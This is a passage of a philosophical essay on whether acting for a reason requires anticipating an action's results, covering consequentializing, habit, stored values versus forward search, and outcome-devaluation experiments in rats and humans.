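Butterfill describes two ways of answering. A "Mentalist" looks at Ashwin's state of mind and says that Sarah's liking lilies is his reason if he is aware of it as a reason and acts on it. A "Teleologist" looks at the function of the action. Perhaps people go on buying flowers because earlier gifts cheered up recipients who liked them. Sarah's liking lilies is then one of the conditions under which the action normally succeeds, which makes it Ashwin's reason whether or not he thinks of it as one.

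Butterfill argues that neither the Mentalist nor the Teleologist can explain every purposive action. A rat that presses a lever to get sugar solution is not aware of its reasons, so the Mentalist cannot explain its action. The Teleologist has trouble explaining why a man overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger, although he knows that bad driving does not impress her. That fact makes his action irrational, but it can't be one of the conditions for the action's success.

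The evidence about the rat is less clear than Butterfill suggests. After experimenters made the rat ill so that it disliked the solution, it kept pressing as vigorously as before and stopped only once the lever had delivered more of it. Butterfill thinks that associations cannot easily explain this, but a stored score for pressing could, because the score would stay high until pressing had a bad result. Hurley reports a more telling result, that rats pressed less if they encountered the disliked food again *before* the test. A score that changes only when pressing has a bad result cannot explain this, so these rats probably used what they knew about what pressing would produce. They may have been unaware of their reasons, but they are not an example of acting without anticipation.

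If there are two kinds of purposive action, the necessity claim could be true of only one. Butterfill writes that, in unreflective action, "all the agent cares about is the outcome". A person who is aware of her reason may be aware of a promise rather than an outcome. Pim fits neither description, since it is not aware of its reasons as reasons and does not represent an outcome.

A Teleologist might still be able to count Pim as acting for a reason. If creatures like Pim have survived because their ancestors gave back what they borrowed, then Pim's offers have the function of returning things to their owners. They normally perform that function only when there has been a loan, so the loan could be Pim's reason. The outcome would be part of the mechanism's history without Pim ever representing it.

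### The thermostat

A thermostat set to 19 degrees switches on the heating when the room is colder. It responds reliably to the cold, and it would leave the heating off if the room were warm. Someone who thinks that Pim acts for a reason needs to explain why the thermostat doesn't.

Fischer and Ravizza's weak standard is the least helpful, because the thermostat meets it if cold is a reason for heating a room. Their full account excludes the thermostat by requiring the agent to recognise a range of reasons and to see itself as a fair target for praise and blame. But these requirements would also exclude Pim, dogs and small children. They are more plausible as requirements for moral responsibility, which is what Fischer and Ravizza were explaining.

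Schlosser's conditions exclude even a thermostat that can display a reason for its behavior. Suppose it shows "The room is below 19 degrees" whenever someone asks why the heating is on. The sensor causes both the heating and the display, so the tendency to display that answer does not help switch on the heating. Silverstein could say that the thermostat, like the woman who flees in panic, responds to a fact but not to any justifying force. But to be sure of that, we would again need to know what justifying force is.

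Mantel can say that the thermostat has no beliefs. In many thermostats, a strip of metal bends in the cold and closes a circuit. The bent strip both indicates the temperature and turns on the heating, and it can't do anything else. A reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot pan is similar. By contrast, Pim's record of the loan leads Pim to offer the umbrella to Ruth and to refuse when Ben asks to borrow it. The record has separate parts for the object and the lender, and Pim can revise either. This largely satisfies Newen and Starzak's account of belief, although Pim might need a wider range of motives to satisfy it fully.

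One could also exclude the thermostat by denying that it is an agent. Steward considers a paramecium, a single-celled creature whose movements may depend entirely on a few factors, such as the temperature and acidity of the water. If so, it may not be an agent, because it has no power to settle what happens. But Pim's behaviour may be just as predictable if it always offers back what it borrows, and so may Ruth's if she always pays her debts. Steward also discusses an approach based on Daniel Dennett's work, on which something is an agent if we can predict its behaviour much better by treating it as one. That would make the difference between Pim and the thermostat a matter of degree.

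Hurley accepts that a thermostat has a simple kind of holism, since it can reach one temperature by different outputs and use the same output for different temperatures. But it cannot make mistakes. If it always stops heating at 17 degrees, nothing in the thermostat makes this a failed attempt at 19 rather than a successful attempt at 17. Hurley suggests that a system can make mistakes if it has more complex forms of control and a setting, such as an evolutionary history, that gives it functions it can fail to perform.

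Several of the more complex forms of control she lists involve prediction. A system might predict the feedback from its movements, or simulate what would happen if it acted differently. If only additions like these could distinguish an agent from a thermostat, acting for reasons would require anticipating consequences after all.

But a system can also deal with the past in complex ways. Suppose Pim watches the neighbours and learns that Ben writes his name on everything. The next time it finds his name on something it borrowed from Ruth, it ignores the name and offers the thing to Ruth, although trusting Ben's labels has never caused it any trouble. Pim is responding to a fact that changes how much another fact counts, which is what Niederl and Virányi want to test for in animals. A simple reflex from names to offers could not do this. If Pim had offered the umbrella to Ben, it would have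 made a mistake by the standard it uses to correct its records.

A sceptic could say that Pim is only a more complicated thermostat and that its corrections are technical adjustments. Hurley says something similar about errors in a system's predictions, which may be local glitches and not mistakes by the whole animal. If so, giving Pim foresight would not be enough to make it an agent. Whatever makes a false prediction the agent's own mistake could presumably make a false memory its own mistake too.

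Because Pim is imaginary, the example counts against the capacity version only if that version is a claim about what acting for a reason requires. Every actual creature that acts for reasons might still be able to look ahead. A defender can also question whether Pim lacks foresight. A borrower has to return what was lent, so a creature that understands loans must represent an action it has not yet performed. But anyone who wants to do something looks ahead in this weak sense, and Pim represents only offering the umbrella to Ruth, not anything that would follow from it.

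## Can every reason be redescribed as an expected outcome?

A defender of the necessity claim can answer that Pim's offer is itself an outcome, because holding out the umbrella brings about a world in which Pim has offered it back. Likewise, if Ruth pays Tom, one result is that she has kept her promise, and perhaps that is the result she wants. This move, called redescription or, in the literature, "consequentializing", restates a reason based on an act feature as a reason to bring about a wide outcome.

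### How redescription works

Philosophers developed redescription for moral theories. A consequentialist theory judges an act by how its outcome ranks against the outcomes of the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that utilitarians tend to include only an act's effects in its outcome, but that it is now standard to include everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act. One can then treat any feature that makes an act wrong in another theory as lowering the rank of the act's outcome. For example, a theory might forbid lying because God's commandments forbid it. Its consequentialist counterpart forbids the same lies, but because it ranks outcomes in which the agent breaks a commandment below outcomes in which she does not.

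Accounts of promising show how broadly an outcome can be defined. *Consequentialism and Promises* (2020) begins with an account based on the value of satisfying people's expectations. Ruth could not produce this narrow outcome if Tom had forgotten the loan. The article then discusses Philip Pettit's suggestion that keeping a promise is good in itself, which would give her payment some value even then.

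Suppose Ruth is selling her bicycle, and a buyer asks whether it has ever been in an accident. It has. A lie would lead to results worth 5 to her and the truth to results worth 3, but she tells the truth. To redescribe her choice, we add 4 for truthfulness:

| Answer | Results | Truthfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Truth | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The sum now matches her choice, but it would with any number above 2. We picked the 4 to fit what she did, so we can't use it to learn what she foresaw or why she chose as she did. One seller might estimate both prices, weigh her honesty against the difference and decide that honesty is worth more. Another might never consider what a lie would earn her. The table fits both sellers, although only the first compared expected results.

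We could try to tell the two sellers apart by raising the stakes. If a lie would lead to results worth 8, the seller who weighs her honesty at 4 will lie, because 8 is more than the total of 7 for telling the truth. If the other seller still tells the truth, we can raise the weight on her honesty from 4 to 6, and the sum will fit her choice again. But if we adjust the weight after every choice, no choice could show that the sum is wrong, so the sum no longer explains her choices.

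The result also depends on whose truthfulness counts. Suppose that lying to the buyer were the only way to make two other sellers tell the truth. If every truthful answer is worth 4, whoever gives it, lying scores 5 + 8 = 13 and honesty scores 3 + 4 = 7. To match the choice of a seller who still refuses to lie, the sum must count only her own truthfulness. Defenders of redescription accept this. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe should not break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Defenders argue that Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps them.

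Some philosophers redescribe theories in terms of outcomes without thinking that outcomes explain what people should do. Seth Lazar does it for convenience, because it lets a theory of duties use the mathematics of decision theory when information is incomplete. Jamie Dreier thinks the original and redescribed versions of a theory differ only as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit. Neither approach gives us reason to think Ruth pays Tom for the sake of an outcome.

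In *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?*, Paul Hurley argues that redescription fails even for Kant's and Aristotle's ethics. He says it either leaves out something that matters to their verdicts or includes everything that matters but no longer yields a substantive form of consequentialism. S. A. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), thinks the more important question is whether we should redescribe a theory, assuming we can.

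### Portmore's case for outcomes

In *Précis*, Douglas Portmore defends a "teleological conception" of reasons, on which someone has more reason to do one thing than another if and only if, and because, she has more reason to want the world that would result. *The teleological conception of practical reasons* (2011) explains why this idea is attractive. Whenever we choose what to do, we also choose which possible world to make actual, and whenever we act intentionally, we aim to make the world go a certain way. Portmore allows that this aim can be very modest, as when someone runs merely to bring it about that she runs.

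Portmore's main argument has two stages. The first is that reasons for acting and reasons for wanting always go together. The second is that reasons for wanting explain reasons for acting, which Portmore defends by comparing this explanation with three others:

- Perhaps reasons for acting explain reasons for wanting. But suppose one savings account pays 2% and another pays 1%. It seems obvious that we should choose the 2% account because we have more reason to want the world in which we earn more.
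- Perhaps something else explains both, such as one world's being better than the other. But a father has more reason to want his own child rescued, and more reason to rescue her, even if it would be slightly better overall if a stranger's more gifted child survived.
- Perhaps the order varies from case to case. Portmore has no knockdown objection to this, but thinks that a single explanation for every case is more powerful and sees no clear counterexample to it.

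Putting money in one of the savings accounts matters only for what it causes, since nobody values doing so for its own sake. Promises may well work differently. In an old objection, the philosophers E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued that if broken promises are bad, they are bad only because it is wrong to break them. Paul Hurley, in *Comments on Douglas Portmore's Commonsense Consequentialism*, similarly thinks that my reasons to bring it about that my promise is fulfilled reflect the reasons I already had to fulfil it.

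Portmore answers that the explanation can start with the value of people. Because Tom has a certain kind of value, Ruth has reason to want her promises to him kept, and so she has reason to keep them. This would also explain why she may break one promise if that is the only way to keep two equally important ones, since she should want to break as few as possible. Portmore also points out that some reasons for wanting can't come from reasons for acting. A man can have reason to want his wife to remember their anniversary without his causing her to, but he can't have reason to bring that about, since he would then be causing her to remember.

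These replies show that Portmore's view is coherent, but they don't show that it is true of promises. If Tom's value can give Ruth a reason to want something, it is hard to see why his value can't directly give her a reason to do something.

A remark in Portmore's reply to Hurley matters more for the necessity claim than this disagreement does. Portmore writes that it doesn't matter to the theory whether the agent actually desired, or aimed at, the outcome. The theory concerns normative reasons. Even if Ruth *ought* to pay Tom because of the world that would result, she might pay him without thinking about that world.

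### Equivalence and dependence

White (2022), in *Action and Production*, divides views like Portmore's into two theses. Both allow wide outcomes.

- The Equivalence Thesis: someone has a reason to perform an action if and only if she has a reason to want some type of outcome and the action would result in an outcome of that type. She has more reason to do one thing than another if and only if she has more reason to want its outcome.
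- The Dependence Thesis: if she has a reason to perform the action, she has it *in virtue of* the fact that the action would result in a type of outcome she has reason to want. The same holds when she has more reason to do one thing than another.

The Equivalence Thesis can be true even if the Dependence Thesis is false. At any given moment, the taller of two flagpoles in a field casts the longer shadow. We can work out either fact from the other, which pole is taller or which shadow is longer, but the heights explain the shadows, not the reverse. Similarly, Ruth might have reason to want her promise kept exactly when she has reason to keep it, because her reason to keep it explains her reason to want it kept. Redescription can supply an outcome to match each of her reasons, but to support the Dependence Thesis it would also have to show that the outcomes explain the reasons.

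### The official and her friend

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon criticised a closely related view of value. As Hurka states it in *Value and Friendship* (2006), the view is that only states of affairs have value and that the only required response to value is to promote it. Scanlon objects that some reasons determine whether other reasons may count, and have nothing to do with how desirable an outcome is.

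The legal philosopher Joseph Raz calls reasons of this kind exclusionary. White gives the example of someone who promises to comment on a colleague's manuscript by the end of the week, although this will take time from her own writing. Normally, the lost time would be a reason not to comment. On Raz's view, the promise removes that reason from consideration rather than outweighing it. In the bicycle sum, by contrast, the 5 for lying counts in full but is outweighed.

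White notes that a defender of outcomes can use the same structure and reply that the promise may also make the lost time irrelevant to which outcome the promiser should prefer. To block that reply, White needs a consideration that may properly affect what someone wants but not what she does.

An official must award a public contract to one of two architects, Green and Brown. Brown's bid is slightly better, but Green is an old friend. The official is permitted to hope, because of their friendship, that Green wins, but not to award Green the contract for that reason. So the friendship is a reason to want an outcome without being a reason to produce it, which contradicts the Equivalence Thesis.

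The defender can reply that we have described the outcomes too narrowly, because they should include the official's motives. She has reason to prefer the outcome in which she hires Brown purely on merit to the one in which she hires Green partly out of friendship. This preference would explain why she should ignore the friendship.

White objects that she cannot act on it. If she hires Brown because she prefers the outcome in which she hires him purely on merit, she is hiring him partly to be someone who hires on merit, so aiming at that outcome prevents her from achieving it. White connects this with a condition on reasons called the Deliberative Constraint, according to which a consideration is a reason for someone to do something only if, when deliberating, she could without irrationality take considerations of that type to support doing it.

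The official might be able to influence her motives indirectly, for instance by having a clerk remove the names from the bids. If she has no such method, she cannot bring about the outcome with the ideal motive. If she also has more reason to want Green to win than to want Brown to win, the outcome theory implies that she should favour her friend, which White thinks is plainly wrong.

White also argues that counting motives as outcomes makes deliberation incoherent. It might be useful in some way for a woman to drink coffee on the ground that she loves Sophocles, but her love of Sophocles is still no reason to drink coffee. If the value of acting from a motive determines which motive she should act from, she can't dismiss her love of Sophocles just because it is irrelevant to coffee. She has to ask whether it would be best to be moved by it anyway. Her answer will rest on further considerations,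 and she can ask the same question about those, and so on, so finding out what she has good reason to do would never settle what to do.

The defender's best response is to challenge the example. Portmore considers a similar objection from Sergio Tenenbaum, in which a parent is hiring for a job and their child applies. If the job is for a neurosurgeon, the parent should give it to the best applicant and should also *want* that applicant to get it, because lives are at stake. If the job is for a butcher and the child is a recovering addict who badly needs work, the parent should both want the child to have the job and give it to her. Portmore admits that less convenient cases may remain, and would weigh them against the theory's advantages. But the butcher example doesn't settle White's case, because we expect more impartiality from someone who spends public money.

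White's argument about motives also applies to Ruth, whose widest possible outcome was that she will have kept her promise because it was a promise. If she pays Tom to bring that about, her reason is that she would like to have acted from a good motive, and "Because I promised to" is no longer the full answer. So a defender who accepts her answer as complete can't redescribe it as an aim that includes her motive. The defender can still say that she aims to keep her promise, whatever her motive, and White allows that a theory of outcomes might accommodate acts done for their own sake.

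### Arranging to do something

White's other example concerns acts of this kind. Marge needs groceries. She could simply drive to the shop, but she decides to smoke her last two cigarettes so that she will have to go and buy more, knowing that she will pick up the groceries while she is there. This would make sense if she feared she would otherwise be too lazy to go, but she has no such fear, and White finds her choice unintelligible. Yet she has reason to want a state of affairs in which she buys groceries, and smoking would lead to it. If reasons were just reasons to produce outcomes, she would have a reason to smoke.

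White considers two explanations that would let the defender keep that reason. One is that stronger reasons outweigh it, such as the harm smoking does to Marge's health. But her plan would be just as strange if she used up her last green tea instead. And if she had already decided to go shopping and smoked a cigarette first because she felt like one, she would do herself the same harm without being irrational in this way. The other explanation is that her attitudes are inconsistent, but White finds no inconsistency among her beliefs and intentions. White concludes that her need for groceries gives her no reason to smoke. Judging that something is a decisive reason to go involves seeing it as a reason to act on, if possible, whereas Marge arranges to go for the sake of cigarettes.

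A defender could also say that smoking doesn't improve Marge's chance of getting the groceries, which is 95% either way. For a lazier woman, whom White calls Midge, smoking might raise the chance from 30% to 90%, which would explain why her plan makes sense. This is a good reply, but if Marge would take the detour whenever she didn't drive straight to the shop, driving straight there doesn't improve her chance either, and she surely has a reason to do that. The defender needs to say what each option should be compared with. Until someone settles this, Marge's case is weaker evidence against outcome theories than the official's.

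Ruth has promised to pay Tom. She could bet Ben 30 pounds that she will pay Tom by Friday, and then pay him to win the bet. If all she wanted was to bring it about that she pays Tom, the bet would be as good a method as any. But if she takes her promise as her reason for paying, the bet is pointless unless she doubts that the promise will be enough to motivate her.

### Wanting to act and wanting that one acts

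Paul Hurley traces the appeal of redescription to an ambiguity in "bringing about". In what he calls the constitutive sense, everyone who acts brings about an outcome. Someone who goes for a walk, for example, brings it about that she goes for a walk. In the rationalizing sense, someone brings about an outcome only if she aims at it and its value is what makes the action worth doing. Everyone could bring about outcomes in the first sense without anyone ever doing so in the second. So although Ruth brought it about that she kept her promise, it doesn't follow that this was her aim.

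The ambiguity is easy to miss on a common view of desire, which holds that the object of a desire is always a proposition the person wants to be true. The philosopher Wayne Sumner describes converting desires into this form as a "simple trick". Wanting a book becomes wanting it to be true that one owns the book, and wanting to walk becomes wanting it to be true that one walks. Beliefs also have propositions as their objects, so the conversion makes desires easy to compare with them. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is supposed to make the world fit it.

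Hurley replies that a possible translation may still be a bad one. Following Talbot Brewer, Hurley distinguishes two claims about a person's desire to walk. The weak claim is that the desire can be satisfied only if the proposition that she walks becomes true. The strong claim is that what she really wants is for that proposition to be true. Everyone can accept the weak claim, but redescription is informative about motives only if the strong claim is true.

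In an example Portmore credits to Howard Nye, someone wants it to be the case that he runs this evening, so he hires a trainer who will force him to. A simple desire to run might not lead him to do that. Portmore suspects that the difference vanishes when the action is immediate, because wanting to run now may be the same as wanting it to be the case that one runs now. The two desires may lead to the same behaviour then, since there is no time to hire a trainer. But two desires can lead to the same behaviour on one occasion and still be different, like Larry's desires for a haircut and for cream soda.

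The translation can also go in the other direction. Hurley points out that we could treat reasons to bring something about as just one kind of reason to act, alongside reasons to go for a walk or keep a promise. Choosing the better savings account would then be one more thing we have reason to do. If both translations are possible, neither shows by itself which kind of reason is basic.

The bicycle sum may also distort honesty by listing it as one good among others. Butterfill remarks that acting with integrity is not one among several goals and need not be a means to an end. It can show in the *way* someone pursues her goals. The honest seller's goal is to sell her bicycle. She need not have a second goal of giving truthful answers, which she could pursue by looking for more questions to answer.

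### A chooser that looks no further than the act

A defender might accept all this and still say that Ruth anticipates a wide outcome, even if it isn't what she values. Before she pays Tom, she represents herself as paying him. If paying him counts as a result of her action, she represents a result. But then the necessity claim may require only that agents know what they are doing.

We can make this precise with the formula for forward search, in which an action's score is Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) × [R + γV(s′)]. Suppose the reward R depends only on the present state s and the action a. It is then the same whichever state comes next, and because the probabilities add up to 1, we can take it out of the sum:

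Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The model of what follows an action, P(s′|s,a), now appears only in the second part. If later rewards don't count (γ = 0), that part disappears and the score is R(s,a). A one-step chooser, which picks the action with the highest R(s,a), needs no model of what its actions lead to.

Suppose a customer asks a machine at a shop's information desk whether the shop has any umbrellas, and the stock record lists none. An answer that matches the record scores 4 and any other answer scores 0, so the machine says "no". It has to represent the question, the record and the answers it could give, but it doesn't represent the customer believing it, leaving or coming back tomorrow.

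In the bicycle example, the same formula with γ = 1 gives the truth a score of 4 + 3 and the lie a score of 0 + 5. Ruth can work out the 4 by comparing her answer with what she knows about the bicycle, but to work out the 3 and the 5, she has to predict what the buyer will do or rely on how such answers have turned out before. Adding the numbers together hides the fact that they require different abilities.

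This case can be redescribed too. An engineer could add an entry to the machine's next state that reads "I have answered correctly", and attach the 4 to reaching that state. The machine would then have a model of a sort, which predicts with certainty that saying "no" leads to having answered correctly. It would give the same answers as before. But it would need only the question, the record and the answer it is considering to make this prediction, and it already needed those to score its answers.

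If such a prediction counts as anticipation, Pim anticipates as well, because it represents the act of offering Ruth the umbrella. The necessity claim would then be hard to refute, and perhaps true, since it is plausible that nobody acts for a reason without some grasp of what she is doing. But the critics deny only that an agent must also anticipate something the act would cause.

The machine shows that a system can compare actions by what they are without predicting their effects. It doesn't refute the necessity claim, however, since it may not act for reasons. According to Butlin, a system isn't an agent if its choices never affect the situation it faces next, and this machine's answers may have no effect on what the next customer asks.

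### Acts that depend on an intended result

The defender can still reply that the machine doesn't recognise lies. On a common definition, someone lies if she says what she believes to be false, intending her hearer to believe it. An actor who says "I am the King of Denmark" on stage isn't lying. A machine that only compares words with a record would treat the actor and the liar alike. To recognise that a statement would be a lie, one has to represent the false belief it would be meant to produce, and that belief is a narrow outcome.

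This reply is partly right. If Ruth rejects an answer because it would be a lie, she may well have to represent the buyer being deceived, and she uses that representation in choosing. She therefore anticipates a result, as she does when she repays Tom.

But the result helps determine what kind of act it is, and it need not be what Ruth cares about. Suppose the buyer has already seen the repair bill and won't believe her if she denies the accident. If she doesn't know this, denying it would be a failed attempt to deceive him. Once she learns about the bill, she has no deception left to prevent, yet she may be just as unwilling to deny the accident. The definition is also open to doubt, because a witness who denies what the whole court has just watched on film seems to be lying, although he can't expect anyone to believe him.

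Other features of an act don't depend on an intended result. A visitor greets a monk on a Friday, and the monk keeps silent because he has vowed not to speak on Fridays. He may foresee that the visitor will be offended, but his silence keeps the vow whatever its effects. To see that speaking would break the vow, he needs to remember it, know that it is Friday and understand that a reply would be speech.

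## Habit, skill and stored values

A monk who has kept silent every Friday for thirty years may no longer think about his vow when he doesn't answer a visitor's greeting. His silence still keeps the vow, but it is less clear that the vow is his reason, since he may now be silent out of habit. People do many things out of habit. If they do some of them for reasons, without considering any expected result, then everyone's daily life contains counterexamples to the single-action version of the necessity claim.

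### Scores learned from past reward

The robot in the corridor could also rely on something like a habit, by keeping only a cached action value for each door and choosing the door with the higher number. After each trip it would adjust the number for the door it had used:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the stored value and r is the reward from the trip. The difference between them, r − Q, is the error. The learning rate α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error that the robot corrects. If α is 0.1, the robot moves Q a tenth of the way towards r.

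Room A is worth 10 and the left door leads there four times out of five, so if the robot tries the left door often enough, the door's stored value will settle at around 8. The right door's value will settle at around 6, and these are the same scores that forward search produced.

Now suppose the charger in room A breaks and the room becomes worthless. A robot that searches forward will go right as soon as it learns this, because its score for going left is now 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0. A robot with only stored values has no entry for room A to correct. It has to go left repeatedly, lowering its score for going left each time it gets nothing.

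| | Left, by forward search | Left, stored value (α = 0.1) | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the charger breaks | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| After news of the breakdown | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| After one unrewarded trip | – | 7.2 | 6 |
| After two | – | 6.48 | 6 |
| After three | – | 5.83 | 6 |

So the second robot goes right only after three wasted trips. Even if we first carried it into room A and let it inspect the broken charger, it would still go left the next time, because the inspection would not change the number for the door.

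A higher learning rate would speed this up. With α = 0.5, a single unrewarded trip would lower the score from 8 to 4. But one trip in five ends in the empty room B even when nothing is wrong, and the robot would then abandon the better door. With α = 0.1 and a score of 8, the robot switches only after three empty rooms in a row, and the chance of that is less than one in a hundred.

Stored values save much calculation. An agent that faces 20 two-way choices in a row would have to compare more than a million possible sequences. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, describe two ways to avoid this. The agent can explore only some of the sequences and risk missing a reward or a danger, or it can store the totals that a search would have produced. If the world changes after it stores them, it usually has to go through the whole sequence, from the first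 decision to the reward, several times before all the relevant totals are right again.

### Rats and food they no longer want

In a procedure called outcome devaluation, psychologists give a rat news like the news about room A. They train the rat to press a lever for food, make the food unattractive to it in a different place, and then test whether it still presses the lever.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in a second. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced anything.

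Nelson (2006) explains in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* that the last step, testing without food, measures what the animal already remembers. If the lever still delivered food that the rat now disliked, even a rat with only a stored score would learn to press less.

In both experiments, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed the lever less than the rats that disliked the free food. Later tests, in which the lever produced food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. The rats must have connected pressing the lever with the particular food it used to bring and combined this with what they had since learned about that food, much as the robot that searches forward does.

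Adams had obtained the opposite result a year earlier. According to Nelson, the rats trained for five days with sugar pellets. On the first day, every press produced a pellet. On each of the next four days, they had a 30-minute session in which a press produced a pellet only after a varying interval that averaged 60 seconds. Adams then paired the pellets with lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. In the test without food, these rats pressed as much as rats without the aversion. They pressed less once pellets were available again, so they had acquired the aversion, but it hadn't reduced their pressing in the earlier test. Nelson infers that their pressing was a habit, controlled by a link between the situation and the response rather than by the pellets' current value.

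Even rats that respond to devaluation don't stop pressing the lever entirely. In his lecture slides *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Action*, Butterfill quotes Dickinson's later comment that some of the pressing appeared "impervious to outcome devaluation" and might have been habitual. Butterfill concludes that "habitual" and "goal-directed" describe processes, not actions, and that both kinds of process can contribute to a single lever press. If so, we can't always sort actions neatly into those that involve anticipation and those that don't.

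A rat may also keep pressing because it lacks information. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then tested them when they were less hungry. The rats pressed just as much as before, unless they had previously eaten the pellets when they were not hungry. The usual explanation, which Daw and colleagues question, is that a rat has to eat the pellets on a full stomach to learn that they are less attractive then. A rat without that experience could be anticipating the pellets and overestimating how much it would enjoy them.

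### When the two methods disagree

Daw and colleagues propose that animals use both methods at once. One system searches a model of the task, the other retrieves stored values, and when they recommend different actions, the more certain estimate prevails. Daw and colleagues use this idea to explain several findings that otherwise look unrelated:

- Rats tend to become insensitive to devaluation after long training. Stored values are unreliable at first, because the animal has had few rewards from which to learn them, and improve with experience.
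- Actions close to the reward tend to remain sensitive. Every further step in a search adds uncertainty, so search is at its best when the food is only one step away.
- Rats that have several responses and several foods to choose from also tend to remain sensitive, even after long training.

The second point makes sense of some odd behaviour. To get food, a rat normally has to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach the tray. In some experiments, rats that no longer wanted the food kept performing the first action in such a sequence but omitted the second. It is hard to see what goal a rat could have in working for food and then leaving it in the tray. But we would expect this behaviour if a stored value controlled the first action and a forecast controlled the second.

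The theory is more persuasive about when each system should take over than about how an animal would work this out. Daw and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty of such estimates is very difficult to compute, and they rely on approximations.

Nelson's own experiments fit the theory fairly well. After long training, rats ignored devaluation, but they became sensitive to it again when Nelson changed how often the lever delivered food or how much it delivered. The rats still had the ability to look ahead but had stopped using it while nothing unusual happened, as defenders of the capacity version would predict.

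### Looking for habits in people

The same shift has been hard to show in humans. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. In a well-known experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, people pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one kind until they were tired of it. Those with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days continued as before. The pattern resembled the one in rats, but three later studies failed to replicate it.

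*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce habits, one of them in an experiment on avoiding electric shocks. After extra training, people responded more often both to the signal that no longer predicted a shock and to the one that still did. They had become more active in general without becoming less sensitive to the outcome. According to the paper, the briefly trained group may have had too little practice for a fair comparison.

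In two of the failed replications of the snack experiment, most people in both groups did not change their behaviour much after eating. The researchers concluded that the task was effective enough to create habits in a single day. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected a simpler explanation, that many people still wanted the snack. They knew they wouldn't have to eat it during the test, so they may have kept pressing to have it later. If so, they were acting on an expected result, and the experimenters had only assumed that they no longer cared about it.

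To test this, the researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. One group of 55 people completed 2 blocks of training in one day, and another of 52 completed 12 over three days. All of them then read that one of the two treasures would now cost them money. The extra training made no difference to how they responded. Most people adjusted to the change, and those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood it. The researchers had predicted a single group of goal-directed people but found two clusters. But when they reanalysed the data from the two snack studies, they again found that apparent habits were more common where the devaluation had not worked well.

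People do have habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also describe experiments in which people who had to respond very quickly fell back on practised responses that no longer served their goals, although the same people chose correctly when they had more time. Perhaps people form habits as rats do but are better at overriding them. In assessing the necessity claim, we therefore can't assume that a person who acts quickly, or as she always does, has no expected result in mind.

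### Skill

Skilled action is even less like the behaviour of the robot with two stored numbers. A basketball player running to where the ball will land doesn't stop to think, but constantly adjusts her movements to the ball and the other players. If predictive models like those described earlier guide her movements, her skill involves more anticipation than most deliberate actions do, though that anticipation may not belong to her as a whole.

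*Automatic* can mean "fast and without thought" or "insensitive to the value of the result". *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity* (2019) offers evidence that an action can be automatic in the first sense without being automatic in the second. The experimenters trained rats on a sequence of actions for 20 or 60 days and then devalued the reward. On an overall measure, the rats with 60 days of practice were just as goal-directed as those with 20, although devaluation had different effects on how quickly the two groups started and finished the sequence. So a jazz musician's fluent reply to a phrase is not, by itself, evidence that she has stopped caring how it will sound.

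### Are habitual actions done for reasons?

A genuine habit counts against the single-action version only if the person acting on it acts for a reason. Philosophers who have written about habit disagree about whether people act for reasons when they act out of habit.

Pollard (2002), in *Habits in action*, argues that habitual actions are usually rational but often not done for reasons. By a habitual action, Pollard means one that the agent has repeated, performs without deliberating or trying, and could still stop herself from performing. When a woman brushes her teeth out of habit, her past behaviour does not give her a reason to do so, just as having bitten his nails for years does not justify a man's biting them now. Her circumstances might give her a reason, but she may be responding to the time of day, to having just walked into the bathroom, or to a craving for peppermint. Pollard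 sees no basis for saying which of these descriptions she had in view when she picked up the brush. If there are reasons for brushing her teeth, Pollard says, she acts "in the dark of them".

Pollard holds that a habitual action can be rational even if it is not done for a reason. People spend most of their waking lives acting out of habit, so if only actions done for reasons were rational, rational agents would hardly ever act rationally. Pollard proposes that an action is rational if and only if it is not irrational. Similarly, building model aeroplanes is legal because no statute forbids it, even if no statute permits it.

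If Pollard is right, habits don't threaten the necessity claim. But the argument requires the agent to be aware of her reason under a definite description as she acts. Accounts that explain acting for a reason by the agent's competence require less. We can also find out what she is responding to without asking what she had in mind. If she would brush her teeth on entering the bathroom at any hour, the room triggers the habit, and if she would do it only in the morning, the time matters too. This identifies the trigger, but we would still need to show that it was her reason.

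Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, discusses habits that people acquire by repeatedly making the same choice. In one example, Sarah meets an author at a party and is asked what she thought of a chapter that she disliked. A lie would spare the author's feelings, and Sarah can't see what good the truth would do. She thinks "I'm no liar" and tactfully admits to some reservations. In another, Chris arrives at a beach where almost everyone is naked, thinks that he doesn't go naked in public, and keeps his trunks on. Both make a choice, but neither considers whether it is a good one.

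Owens compares habits with policies. Suppose a man runs every lunchtime because he thinks it will add five years to his life. If he learns that running is more likely to give him a seizure, it no longer makes sense for him to run as a matter of policy. A habit doesn't need a constant purpose. Someone may walk on Monday because the sun is shining, on Tuesday to get away from her work and on Wednesday to escape a family row. By Friday she walks every day, and she may go on doing so when none of those reasons applies. Stored values are similar, since a single number can combine past rewards of different kinds.

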